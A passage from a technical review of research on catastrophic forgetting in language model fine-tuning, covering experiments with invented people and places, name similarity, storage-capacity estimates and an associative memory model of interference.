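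The memory model also helps explain why replay has limited benefit. Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of 128 old facts throughout fine-tuning and measured recall of the others. At the low point, recall was 50% with replay and 17% without, because the replayed facts counteract the common shift. By the end, it was 62% with replay and 54% without, because replay does little for the slower loss, which affects each fact separately.

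This explanation fits the real-fact experiments fairly well, because the new and old facts involved the same relations. Their answers probably overlapped a great deal, which left little reason for a common shift. But it fits Zucchet and colleagues' experiment badly. Their new people had the same possible cities, employers and universities as the old ones, which should have prevented the collapse according to this explanation. The two teams' transformers were similar in size, and their learning rates were close.

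The models differed in how much they had already stored, which might matter. Zucchet and colleagues' transformer had learned about 64,000 people, and Palit and colleagues' about 4,000. Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues' attention-free network had stored 32 pairs per hidden neuron, and Palit and colleagues' had stored two. A fuller memory may be easier to disrupt, but neither team tested this, and the early collapse in the original experiment has no established explanation.

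### When one type of fact is entirely new

Dang and colleagues used invented people to study how best to distribute new facts across the training data. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, has 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. The facts aren't completely independent, since everyone dies 30 to 100 years after birth. The extra pre-training covered the known third and the held-out third of the people, and the remaining third were unknown to the model.

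Dang and colleagues first fine-tuned their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on questions about all four attributes of known people to get a baseline. They then replaced every question about one attribute with a question about unknown people and kept the questions about the other three attributes unchanged. The table gives accuracy on held-out people in percent and losses from the baseline in percentage points. The last column covers real facts from EntityQuestions.

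| Attribute made unknown | Accuracy on that attribute | Loss | Mean loss on the other three | Loss on real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 → 25.2 | 29.7 pp | 1.7 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Death year | 65.0 → 32.2 | 32.8 pp | 1.7 pp | 3.1 pp |
| Major | 51.9 → 24.4 | 27.5 pp | 1.0 pp | 3.4 pp |
| University | 44.2 → 17.9 | 26.3 pp | 1.6 pp | 5.6 pp |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on the affected attribute and very little on the others. The losses on real facts were small in absolute terms, from a baseline of only 19.9%. The original model could answer those questions at least some of the time, so the extra training had probably already made it forget many of the answers. The model didn't fully know the held-out biographies either, with baseline accuracies of 44% to 65%.

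It's unclear how much of the large loss comes from interference, because some of it may come from a lack of practice. The model had read about the held-out people in biographies, but it still had to learn to answer questions about them. In the baseline run, it practised answering questions about birth years it already knew. It got no such practice when all the birth-year questions were about unknown people. A run without birth-year questions would show how much the missing practice matters, but Dang and colleagues don't describe one.

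The timing also suggests that lack of practice played a part. The model had lost 52% of its baseline accuracy on the affected attribute after one pass through the data, and 49% after 20 passes. The drop in accuracy didn't grow as the model learned more of the unknown facts, from about half after three passes to more than 95% after 20.

In further runs, Dang and colleagues varied the number of unknown facts within one attribute and either kept or removed the remaining known questions about that attribute. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed them, and even a few unknown facts then reduced it severely. The overall share of unknown facts can't explain the difference, because it is nearly the same in both cases. If each attribute has 1,000 questions, 50 unknown ones make up 1.3% of the training data when the known ones stay and 1.6% when they are removed.

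Dang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity within one type of fact causes more of the loss than the overall share of new facts does. Their data would come close to supporting this if the known questions had no effect of their own, but removing those questions also removes the practice they provide. A cleaner test would compare two ways of making a quarter of the training data unknown, replacing either all of one attribute or a quarter of each of the four. The experiment does show that a few known examples of the same type give a lot of protection against the loss.

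They also built 12 reasoning tasks, three for each attribute, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd or which of two people died first. Replacing the people in one task with unknown ones lowered accuracy on that task by 31 pp on average, ranging from 6.5 to 58.6 pp. Dang and colleagues report that accuracy also fell on other reasoning tasks about the same attribute, but their detailed results show almost no change on average. Accuracy on direct questions about the attribute fell by 2.8 pp on average, with nearly all of the drop in three of the 12 runs.

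The spread seems to follow wording more than meaning. When Dang and colleagues rewrote the test questions, losses averaged 18.8% for similar wording with the same meaning, 16.6% for similar wording with a different meaning, and 6.7% for different wording with the same meaning. The exact figures are hard to reconcile with the detailed results, but the gap between similar and different wording is large.

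### Attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues propose that learning new facts weakens the model's attention to the name in the question, which leaves it relying on the surrounding words. They measured the attention weight on the name just before the model produced the answer. Both this weight and accuracy were lower when an attribute had more unknown facts.

Dang and colleagues measured the weakening against a model fine-tuned on known facts, whereas Zucchet and colleagues, who found stable attention, compared a model with itself before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on known facts increases attention to names, so some of the apparent weakening may only be the absence of that increase. This may partly explain why the two findings appear to contradict each other.

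Dang and colleagues tested whether attention causes the loss by penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers. This substantially reduced the loss on the affected attribute and on real facts. But on real facts, attention to the name fell even further than without the penalty, so restored attention can't explain the improvement there. The penalty applies both to how attention is distributed and to the information that the attention layers pass on. Palit and colleagues traced almost half of the shift to the weights that determine this information, so the penalty may have worked by protecting those weights.

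Dang and colleagues tested a remedy, KnownPatch, that puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. They trained the model first on unknown facts only and then on known ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy on held-out people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real facts was slightly higher. Spreading the same known facts throughout training worked less well, even at 5%. Attention to the name also increased with KnownPatch, but this doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

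KnownPatch helped considerably even with an attribute that the known facts in the final stage didn't cover. The model can't have relearned the lost answers from those facts, so it must still have had many of the answers stored. The evaluation focused on old facts, so it's still unclear how many of the new ones survive the final stage, which matters to developers who want to add knowledge.

### From invented people to real facts

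The small transformers were trained only on biographies, so the facts about each new person resembled everything they had already learned, in both wording and the kind of fact. A large pre-trained model has also learned about chemistry, cooking and many other subjects that have little in common with biographies. The fraction of knowledge that a small transformer loses therefore can't be used to estimate the fraction a large model would lose.

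Invented people also have names that reveal nothing about them, whereas real names often contain hints. A car's name, for instance, may suggest a carmaker. Palit and colleagues' two OLMo runs indicate that this difference could affect forgetting. With invented people, recall of old facts fell to 28% and then rose to 38% as the model learned the new facts. With real products, recall fell more slowly and never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that a shared shift towards carmakers keeps helping the model with new cars, so training does not reverse it. However, the two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and OLMo was the only pre-trained model they tested.

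## Varying how closely new names resemble known ones

If new facts damage old ones because the entities resemble each other, changing the new entities' names should change the amount of damage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen 2.5-1.5B the locations of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

### Realistic names and random identifiers

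Every new fact in the experiment answered the question "Which country is X located in?", so only the name differed between the two conditions.

To make realistic names, Kaplan and colleagues split real place names into tokens and sorted these into three pools, for the beginning, middle and end of a name. They then combined a first and a last token, sometimes with a middle one, and discarded any result that matched a real place. Each identifier was "Loc_" followed by eight random hexadecimal digits. They assigned each invented place a real country at random, with all countries about equally common.

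The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In every run, the model learned all of them and still answered at least 90% of the known facts in its training data correctly. Failure to learn the new facts therefore can't explain why the model kept its old knowledge in the identifier runs.

Kaplan and colleagues measured losses from the model's peak held-out accuracy of about 98%, which it reached once it had learned the question format. After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy had fallen by 39 percentage points, to about 59%. With identifiers instead of realistic names, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points however many facts the model learned.

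The gap was already clear at 10,000 new facts, when the model had lost 10.3 pp with realistic names and 2.1 pp with identifiers. The 10.3 pp loss is not far from the 15 pp that the same model lost after learning 8,000 real unknown facts, although those covered four relations. Learning facts about invented places thus seems to do roughly as much damage as learning facts about real ones, as long as the invented names look real.

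The number of new facts also matters, but mostly when the names are realistic. Increasing it from 10,000 to a million made the loss almost four times as large with realistic names, but added at most about 2 percentage points with identifiers. A general tendency to guess doesn't easily explain this difference, because the model had equally many unknown facts to answer with both kinds of name.

### Names that are only partly realistic

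Realistic names and identifiers differ in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens in each realistic name with tokens like those in identifiers.

They then measured key overlap, which is how similar the model's internal representations of new names are to its representations of real city names. Before fine-tuning, they ran 5,000 names of each kind through the model and recorded the vector at each name's last token. Key overlap is the average cosine similarity between these vectors and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

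As a second measure, they trained a simple classifier on the same kind of vector to tell cities from things that aren't places. On average, it gave real cities a 0.91 probability of being cities. The table shows its results for the invented names, along with key overlap and the loss after 10,000 new facts.

| Kind of name | Key overlap | Probability of being a city | Loss from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
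| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 pp |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 pp |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 pp |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 pp |

The loss increases with key overlap at every step. Since the overlap was there before fine-tuning, it can't be a by-product of the damage.

The order of the four kinds is more reliable than the overlap values, which come from the model's last layer. The order was the same at every layer after the earliest ones, and it held in two further samples of 2,000 names. But when Kaplan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a name, all four kinds came close to the maximum similarity in the middle layers. The classifier was less consistent, because it ranked the names clearly only in the last few layers and its ranking didn't hold in one of the two smaller samples.

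The loss isn't proportional to overlap either. Raising overlap from 0.45 to 0.58 added 1.7 pp to the loss, while the smaller increase from 0.58 to 0.64 added 3.4 pp. Four points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account predicts only the order of the losses. The first increase may have added little because some realistic names have only two tokens, and replacing both would leave nothing realistic in them.

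### Changing the answers instead of the names

The damage could also depend on the answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece might make the model more likely to answer "Greece" for real places, whereas learning that it is in an invented country would be less likely to interfere with answers about real places. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the million-fact experiment with three kinds of answer for each kind of name.

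| Name of the place | Real country | Realistic invented country | Identifier as country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 38 pp | 38 pp | 41 pp |
| Random identifier | 4 pp | 4 pp | 4 pp |

Changing the type of name changed the loss by at least 34 pp, while changing the type of answer changed it by at most 3 pp. When the places had realistic names, answers that look nothing like a country did as much damage as real countries. (Kaplan and colleagues report the loss for realistic names with real countries as 39 pp in their main text and 38 pp in these detailed results.)

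This seems to conflict with Palit and colleagues' finding that the choice of new answers determines whether recall of old facts collapses early in training. But that collapse is partly temporary, and the losses Kaplan and colleagues report were measured after the model had learned all the new facts. Invented countries could have caused a deeper drop partway through training that disappeared by the end. The known facts in the training data, which have real countries as answers, may also have prevented the model from shifting towards invented countries in general.

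In Palit and colleagues' simple memory model, the temporary loss depends on the similarity between questions as well as on the answers. When they reduced the component that all the question vectors share, the collapse became slower and weaker until only gradual forgetting remained. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, which concern the lasting loss, the name matters far more than the answer.

### Whether the model runs out of room

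If interference came from a lack of storage, a million identifiers should do about as much damage as a million realistic names, because the model must store the same number of new answers. But the losses differed by a factor of about ten, which is the strongest evidence against this explanation.

Estimates of how many bits a model can store provide a separate check. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They used the probabilities each model gave to the right names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its number of parameters.

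When the training data presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the best models stored at least 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit estimate therefore applies to facts that a model has had ample opportunity to learn.

For a million new places and about 200 possible countries, the calculation is

bits per answer = log₂(200) ≈ 7.64

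bits for a million answers ≈ 7.6 million

capacity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters ≈ 2 × 1.5 billion = 3 billion bits

The answers would take up about 0.25% of the model's capacity.

The names take up space too. The model doesn't have to reproduce a name, because the question supplies it, but it does have to distinguish a million names. Storing every name in full gives a generous upper limit on the space needed. An identifier has eight hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, or 32 bits. A realistic name has at most three tokens. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token takes at most 17.2 bits and the name at most 52. With the answers included, a million facts would need up to 40 million bits with identifiers and up to 59 million with realistic names.

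Other estimates of capacity vary. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which can only be memorised, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 0.78 bits, also from random data. Its models were tiny (the smallest could store only about 4,900 bits), so the figure may not apply to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

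The table shows how much of the model's capacity a million realistic places would need under each estimate, using the upper limit of 59 million bits.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 1.5B model | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.4 billion bits | 1.1% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 3.0 billion bits | 2.0% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 1.5 billion bits | 3.9% |
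| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 1.2 billion bits | 5.0% |

These shares don't show that the model had any free space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain up to 14 billion bits of knowledge, several times what a model of this size could hold. Pre-training may well have filled the model's capacity.

But even a full model would have to lose only 1% to 5% of its contents to make room for the new places. If that loss were spread evenly, the model would lose a similar share of the held-out facts. Instead, its accuracy on them fell from 98% to 59%, a loss of about 40% of the answers it had been getting right. The mismatch is even larger with 10,000 new places, which need at most 0.05% of the model's capacity, even by the lowest capacity estimate. After training on them, the model lost about a tenth of its correct answers.

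Realistic pre-training data could weaken this argument, because much of it contains little useful knowledge, but a lack of room still can't explain the 10.3 pp loss. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful knowledge from facts presented 100 times. This would leave a model with 1.5 billion parameters only about 75 million bits of useful knowledge. A million new places could displace most of that knowledge if they displaced nothing else, but storing 10,000 places would take less than 1% of those bits.

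The conclusion therefore holds even after allowing for the space needed to store names, the lower capacity estimates and the possibility that the model was already full. But it applies only to the capacity of the whole model. The part of the network that handles place names could be short of space even if the rest is not, and identifiers might be stored elsewhere. A local limit like this would be hard to distinguish from overwriting, since in either case new facts would mainly damage similar old ones.

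### Whether identifiers are a separate kind of input

One objection to the comparison is that the identifiers look more like computer code than place names. Because they all begin with "Loc_", the model could learn a separate way of answering questions with that prefix and still answer ordinary questions as before. If training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess, training on identifiers might make it guess only about identifiers, while training on realistic names would make it guess about ordinary places, including real ones. The difference between 39 and 4 pp would then come from which questions the model guesses on, without any old fact being overwritten.

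There is some evidence that a model could do this. The classifier's results suggest that Qwen represented identifiers differently from cities before fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model can use a fixed marker to separate types of data. When they put a special token at the start of every useful text, junk data reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 2 instead of 20, although they didn't tell the model what the token meant. That experiment measured storage during pre-training, so it makes the objection plausible but doesn't show that guessing works the same way.

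A habit of guessing can also depend on the kind of question. According to Dang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. But the model already knew the answers to the held-out questions, so for the objection to hold, the habit would have to override that knowledge.

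The results for partly realistic names rule out the simplest form of the objection. The two kinds of partly realistic name produced losses of 3.8 and 7.2 pp. If the model treated every name with an identifier token as a separate kind of input, both losses should have been about 2 pp, as with full identifiers. If it treated only full identifiers that way, both should have been about 10 pp.

The model could still produce these averages with a strict division if it treated some partly realistic names as places and others as identifiers. As a rough illustration, if the loss is proportional to the share of names treated as places, that share would have to be about 62% with one token replaced and 21% with two. The classifier's averages can't rule this out, because an average probability of 0.50 could mean either that every name looks somewhat like a city or that about half the names look convincing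 and the rest don't.

A guessing habit could also affect questions more strongly the more the names in them resemble the new ones, which would produce the same pattern as overwriting. The graded experiment is therefore good evidence that similarity controls how far the damage spreads, but it doesn't show whether the model is learning particular wrong answers or a greater tendency to guess.

The model's wrong answers could help to distinguish overwriting from a general habit of guessing. If overwriting is the cause, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries it has learned for the invented names most similar to "Milan". A general habit of guessing should not produce this pattern. In Palit and colleagues' simple memory model, old facts gradually drift towards the answers of the most similar new ones. Total losses like those in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment can't show whether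 the same happens to real place names in Qwen.

### Spelling and other limits

Realistic names could also do damage by making the model stop using spelling as a clue to location. The ending "-stadt", for example, suggests that a place is in Germany. The invented names recombine pieces of real ones but are assigned random countries, so training on them teaches the model that spelling doesn't predict location. The model could then get held-out questions wrong that it had previously answered by guessing from spelling, without losing any stored facts. This would still count as interference, but not as one fact overwriting another.

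This explanation predicts the same order of losses as key overlap does, because full identifiers contain no misleading pieces of place names, and partly realistic names contain fewer than fully realistic ones. The effect should also grow with the number of new facts, because each piece then appears with more countries. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the losses fall mainly on real places whose names indicate the country. If the model also becomes less accurate at locating places with uninformative names, lost spelling clues can't be the whole explanation.

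Recombining tokens also makes it hard to tell which kind of similarity matters. Bergadena resembles Bergamo both in looking like a place name and in containing the same token. Shared tokens could matter in names as they did in Dang and colleagues' questions, where damage tracked similarity in wording more than similarity in meaning. But the wording around the name was identical for realistic names and identifiers, so it can't explain the difference between them. A test with realistic names built from tokens that don't occur in the held-out names would separate the effect of shared spelling from that of a shared type of entity.

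The low losses from identifiers may also depend on the known facts in the training data. Palit and colleagues' OLMo model, whose training data included none, lost far more after learning about just 250 invented people. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but training on identifiers without known facts would show how much of the protection comes from the names alone.

Kaplan and colleagues ran these tests on only one model and one relation. Place names often hint at a country, which makes this relation unusually favourable for finding an effect of names. Using one relation also leaves open whether similarity between names can explain the damage to unrelated relations seen in the experiments with real facts.

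## Changes inside the network and a memory model that predicts them

If learning about Bergadena damages what a model knows about Milan, the model's internal representation of Milan may change. Kaplan and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen 2.5-1.5B while it learned 10,000 facts about invented places. They also built a simple mathematical model of memory to explain why realistic names do more harm than random identifiers.

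### How known entities move

A transformer represents each token as a vector, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. Kaplan and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of a place's name. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one reflects the whole name. They took it from layer 14 of 28, because earlier research had found that language models represent whole words and names most reliably in the middle layers. They then compared its direction with its direction before fine-tuning:

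hidden-state drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the hidden state before fine-tuning and the hidden state now

They averaged this over the held-out known facts. A drift of 0 means the direction hasn't changed, and a drift of 1 means it has turned by 90 degrees.

Drift reached about 5% within the first epoch, whether the new places had realistic names or identifiers. It stayed there with identifiers, but with realistic names it kept rising to about 11% as the model learned the new facts. A drift of 5% corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, and 11% to about 27 degrees.

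The first 5% doesn't seem to be harmful, because accuracy on the held-out facts rose to its peak while the model learned the question format. The further increase appeared only with realistic names, which also caused the larger loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore attribute this increase to the overlap between new and known names.

The representations of known places also moved relative to one another. Kaplan and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between pairs of held-out places changed by about 0.07 on average, whereas it would have stayed the same if all the representations had turned together. In small transformers, Palit and colleagues found a shared shift early in training and separate movements for individual facts later. The rearrangement in Qwen resembles the later stage.

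Known places such as Milan moved away from the invented places, and the average cosine similarity between the two groups fell by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model forms separate clusters for the new places and displaces their neighbours. They compare this with *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of knowledge editing, in which researchers change selected facts in a trained model. That study also found that changing one entity displaced others near it.

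Fine-tuning also changed the model's candidate answers. A question about an invented place and one about a known place with the same answer shared about 45% of their most probable tokens before fine-tuning and about 17% afterwards. However, the model's ranking of answers for invented places moved closer to the original model's ranking for known places, with the correlation rising from 0.32 to 0.40.

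Kaplan and colleagues interpret both changes as signs of interference. The measures don't contradict each other, since only the second uses the original model as a reference. But if both convergence and divergence count as support, the measures are not a very strict test of the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues also report them only for realistic names, so it's unclear whether learning identifiers would change them too.

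### A memory made of keys and answers

The memory model's one premise is that new facts go into the same store as old ones. Kaplan and colleagues follow *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) in treating factual recall as a lookup from one vector to another. Each subject x has a key k, its internal representation. Each answer y has a vector u, the output direction that raises that answer's score. In the simplest version, every key has length 1.

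To store a fact, the memory multiplies the answer vector by the key, which produces a matrix. The whole store is the sum of these matrices:

W = sum over all stored facts of u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

To answer a question, the memory multiplies W by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer vector:

score of answer y for subject x = u(y) · W k(x)

Multiplying a stored fact by a new key returns that fact's answer vector, scaled by the overlap between the fact's own key and the new one. A question about Milan therefore retrieves Italy at full strength, because Milan's key overlaps completely with itself. It also retrieves every other stored answer more weakly, in proportion to how closely that subject's key resembles Milan's. The model outputs the answer with the highest score, so this leakage is harmless as long as Italy scores highest.

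Fine-tuning changes the store. The model converts its scores into probabilities, and the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the training answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to an answer's score is that answer's current probability, minus 1 if it is the training answer. One step on a new fact therefore changes W by

ΔW = η (u(new) − ū) k(new)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Like a stored fact, the change has rank one, meaning it is a single vector multiplied by a single key. It adds the new answer and subtracts the model's current prediction, ū, both under the new key.

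Multiplying this change by an old subject's key gives the effect on the old fact:

change in score of y = η × [u(y) · (u(new) − ū)] × [k(new) · k(old)]

The first bracket is the answer term, and the second is the key overlap. The answer term is the same for every old subject, so the key overlap determines which old facts get the strongest push. As the model learns the new fact, ū approaches u(new) and the push fades. This would explain why the loss levels off once the model has fitted the new facts.

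A large overlap isn't always harmful. If the new fact places Bergadena in Italy, the step raises Italy's score for Milan too. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, reach a similar conclusion from a different mathematical model. In their model, a new task causes the most forgetting when it uses the same internal features as an old one but relates them differently to the answer. Tasks interfere little when they use separate features or use the same features in the same way. The invented places have random countries, so most of their answers conflict with those of similar known places.

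### A worked example

Suppose the memory contains only the fact that Milan is in Italy. Milan's key is (1, 0) and Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. The answer vectors are (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 1) for Greece. With a learning rate of 1, one step on "Bergadena is in Greece" works as follows:

1. Before the step, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, simply because its key resembles Milan's.
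2. The probability of Italy for Bergadena is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0) ≈ 0.69, and the probability of Greece is 0.31. The average answer vector ū is therefore (0.69, 0.31).
3. The vector that training adds is (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69).
4. Milan receives 0.8 of this, which is about (−0.55, 0.55). Its scores become 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece.

The memory now returns Greece as Milan's country. If the new name's key had an overlap of 0.1 with Milan's, Milan's scores would be about 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece, and the memory would still return Italy. The table also lists the average overlaps that Kaplan and colleagues measured in Qwen's last layer, 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for identifiers.

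| Key overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece | Answer after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Greece |
| 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Italy |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Italy |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Italy |

Repeating the step would change Milan's answer on the second step at an overlap of 0.71 and on the third at 0.45. At an overlap of 0.1, the change would take roughly 10,000 steps, because the error on the new fact soon becomes tiny. In this small memory, an overlap of 0.45 therefore protects Milan's answer much less than the experiment with identifiers would suggest.

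### From one new fact to many

Training on each new fact pushes on the old ones, and Kaplan and colleagues divide the combined push from thousands of new facts into a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part shifts the model's answers about old facts towards the new answers and away from its current guesses about the new subjects. Under their assumptions, this part stays bounded however many new facts there are, and it shrinks as the model learns them.

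The worked example has only a systematic part, because its two answer vectors are perpendicular. In a real model they aren't exactly perpendicular, so a step that writes "Greece" also slightly raises or lowers the scores of other countries. Kaplan and colleagues treat the answer vectors as random directions, which makes these side effects smaller in a space with more dimensions. The side effects partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of new facts. This leads to the forgetting relation:

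probability of losing an old fact ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

The function g decreases as the quantity in brackets grows. The terms are:

- m is the margin, the gap before fine-tuning between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer.
- η is the learning rate.
- S is the accumulated squared overlap, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and every new key. It equals the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap.
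- d is the number of dimensions in the vectors.

An old fact is more likely to survive fine-tuning if the model was more confident in it or has more dimensions, and less likely to survive if the learning rate or the accumulated overlap is higher. Doubling every overlap has the same effect as learning four times as many new facts, since both double the square root of S. The memory model also helps explain why penalizing changes to a model's outputs protects old facts better than penalizing changes to its weights.

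### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

With 10,000 new facts, the memory model correctly ranks the four kinds of name, from identifiers to fully realistic names. It also correctly predicts that more new facts cause a larger loss when the names are realistic. However, Kaplan and colleagues present the model as an explanation of results they already had, which is weaker support than correctly predicting the result of a new experiment.

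When Palit and colleagues' memory model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. This suggests overwriting rather than general guessing, though the model is only a small two-layer network.

The forgetting relation is less accurate when both the kind of name and the number of facts change. For a million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² = 202,500. For 10,000 realistic names, S can't exceed 10,000, even if every new key were identical to the old one. The relation therefore predicts more damage from the million identifiers, but the model lost about 4 pp with them and 10.3 pp with the realistic names.

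Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap between identifiers and real places negligible, which is hard to reconcile with its measured value of 0.45. Part of that value may come from a component that all hidden states share. Known facts in the training data could counteract pushes along this component, so that only the remaining overlap causes lasting damage. If the shared part were 0.45, subtracting it would leave the identifiers with almost no overlap, and the predicted ranking would be correct. But the prediction would then depend on the amount subtracted, which Kaplan and colleagues don't specify.

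The prediction about margins has mixed support. A model should have a larger margin for HighlyKnown facts than for MaybeKnown ones, so it should lose a smaller share of them. Qwen did so when its training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, but the model that Gekhman and colleagues trained on unknown facts alone lost a larger share of HighlyKnown facts. The second result contradicts the prediction, although SliCK categories are only a rough guide to margins.

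### What the derivation assumes

The derivation holds the keys fixed while the store changes, but the drift measurements show that the keys move. This memory model predicts no drift, so the drift isn't evidence for it. The movement could also change the results, because known and invented places moved apart on average. Their overlap therefore fell during training, and later pushes should have been weaker than the original overlap implies.

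A more general formula by Ren and Sutherland doesn't require fixed keys. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it in research on models that refuse harmless requests:

change in log-probabilities for an old question ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the error on the new question, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how much the gradients for the two questions overlap across all the network's parameters. If training can change only W, K reduces to the key overlap multiplied by the overlaps between answer vectors, as in the simpler memory model. Researchers could measure K for real and invented places without assuming where the network stores its facts. However, the formula is accurate only for one small step at a time. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same approach, also cautions that extending it to language model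 fine-tuning isn't straightforward.

The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers is correct for the old question. Neither is true in the experiments, where the answers come from about 200 countries, so each country is the answer to roughly 50 of 10,000 new questions, or 5,000 of a million. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that random side effects still increase with overlap as long as the amount of repetition stays the same.

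That argument applies to the comparison of four kinds of name at 10,000 facts, but not to the comparison between 10,000 facts and a million, where repetition increases a hundredfold. When answers repeat, the systematic part may also keep growing. Thousands of new facts could pull Milan towards Greece while thousands of others pull it towards Italy, and the outcome would depend on which group has keys closer to Milan's.

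To turn the size of the pushes into a probability, Kaplan and colleagues assume that the random part follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. They call this step heuristic and use the relation only to rank conditions by expected loss. A rough calculation suggests that the relation is unreliable for predicting the size of the loss. If every old fact had the same margin, a Gaussian that gave a 4% loss for a million identifiers would give only about 13% for a million realistic names, whereas the observed loss was 39 percentage points.

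The memory model also simplifies the network to a single store, although real transformers spread facts across many layers. Kaplan and colleagues show that the loss should still increase with overlap if several stores contribute to an answer. But each store may read a different version of the key, so researchers would need to know which layers matter to calculate the total.

### Moved keys or overwritten associations

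Drift accompanies the loss but may not cause it. The same updates could move Milan's hidden state and separately change what later layers do with it. The average drift also seems too small by itself to make a model lose a fact. In the worked example, turning Milan's key by 27 degrees would lower Italy's score from 1 to 0.89, which wouldn't change the answer. But the hidden states of some places may have moved much further than the average, or in a more harmful direction. A simple first check would be to compare the drift of the places the model lost with that of the places it kept.

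A stronger test would combine layers from two copies of the model, one saved just after the first epoch, when the model has learned the question format but few new facts, and one saved at the end of training. Researchers would run the first 14 layers of one copy, pass all their hidden states to the last 14 layers of the other, and ask the combined model about places that only the earlier copy gets right.

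| First 14 layers | Last 14 layers | If moved keys caused the loss | If overwritten associations caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Later copy | Right answer returns | Answer stays wrong |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | Answer stays wrong | Right answer returns |

If both combinations gave wrong answers, either change might be enough to cause the loss, but if both gave right answers, the loss would require both changes. A mismatch between the copies could also cause errors, so researchers should repeat the test with a model that has learned identifiers. That model keeps nearly all of its old answers, so any drop in accuracy after combining its layers would show how much harm the procedure itself does.

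*Reason to Rote* (2025) used a similar method to study models that had memorised incorrect labels. It replaced activations in the feed-forward layers with activations from a copy of the model saved before memorisation. As a control, it used activations from a different prompt, which helps separate the effect of using the earlier copy from the effect of replacing activations at all.

*TULIP* (2026), a study of how to remove facts from language models, points out that a right answer after such a swap doesn't show that the transferred hidden state contained the fact if the receiving layers already store it. In the combined model, the earlier copy's last 14 layers can supply "Italy" themselves, so they may need only a state that still identifies Milan. The swap is therefore enough to test whether a key still works.

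The other combination is harder to interpret because the earlier copy's first 14 layers may already have retrieved "Italy". If they have, a right answer wouldn't show that the later copy's associations are intact. The point at which a network has formed its answer also varied widely between inputs in *TULIP*'s experiments, so researchers should repeat the test with the division at several layers.

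Whether a change counts as a moved key or an overwritten association also depends on the layer. What one layer retrieves becomes part of the next layer's input, so an association overwritten in layer 10 can show up as a moved key in layer 14. The test can therefore show whether the harmful change is before or after a particular layer, but it can't classify the whole network's loss as one kind or the other.

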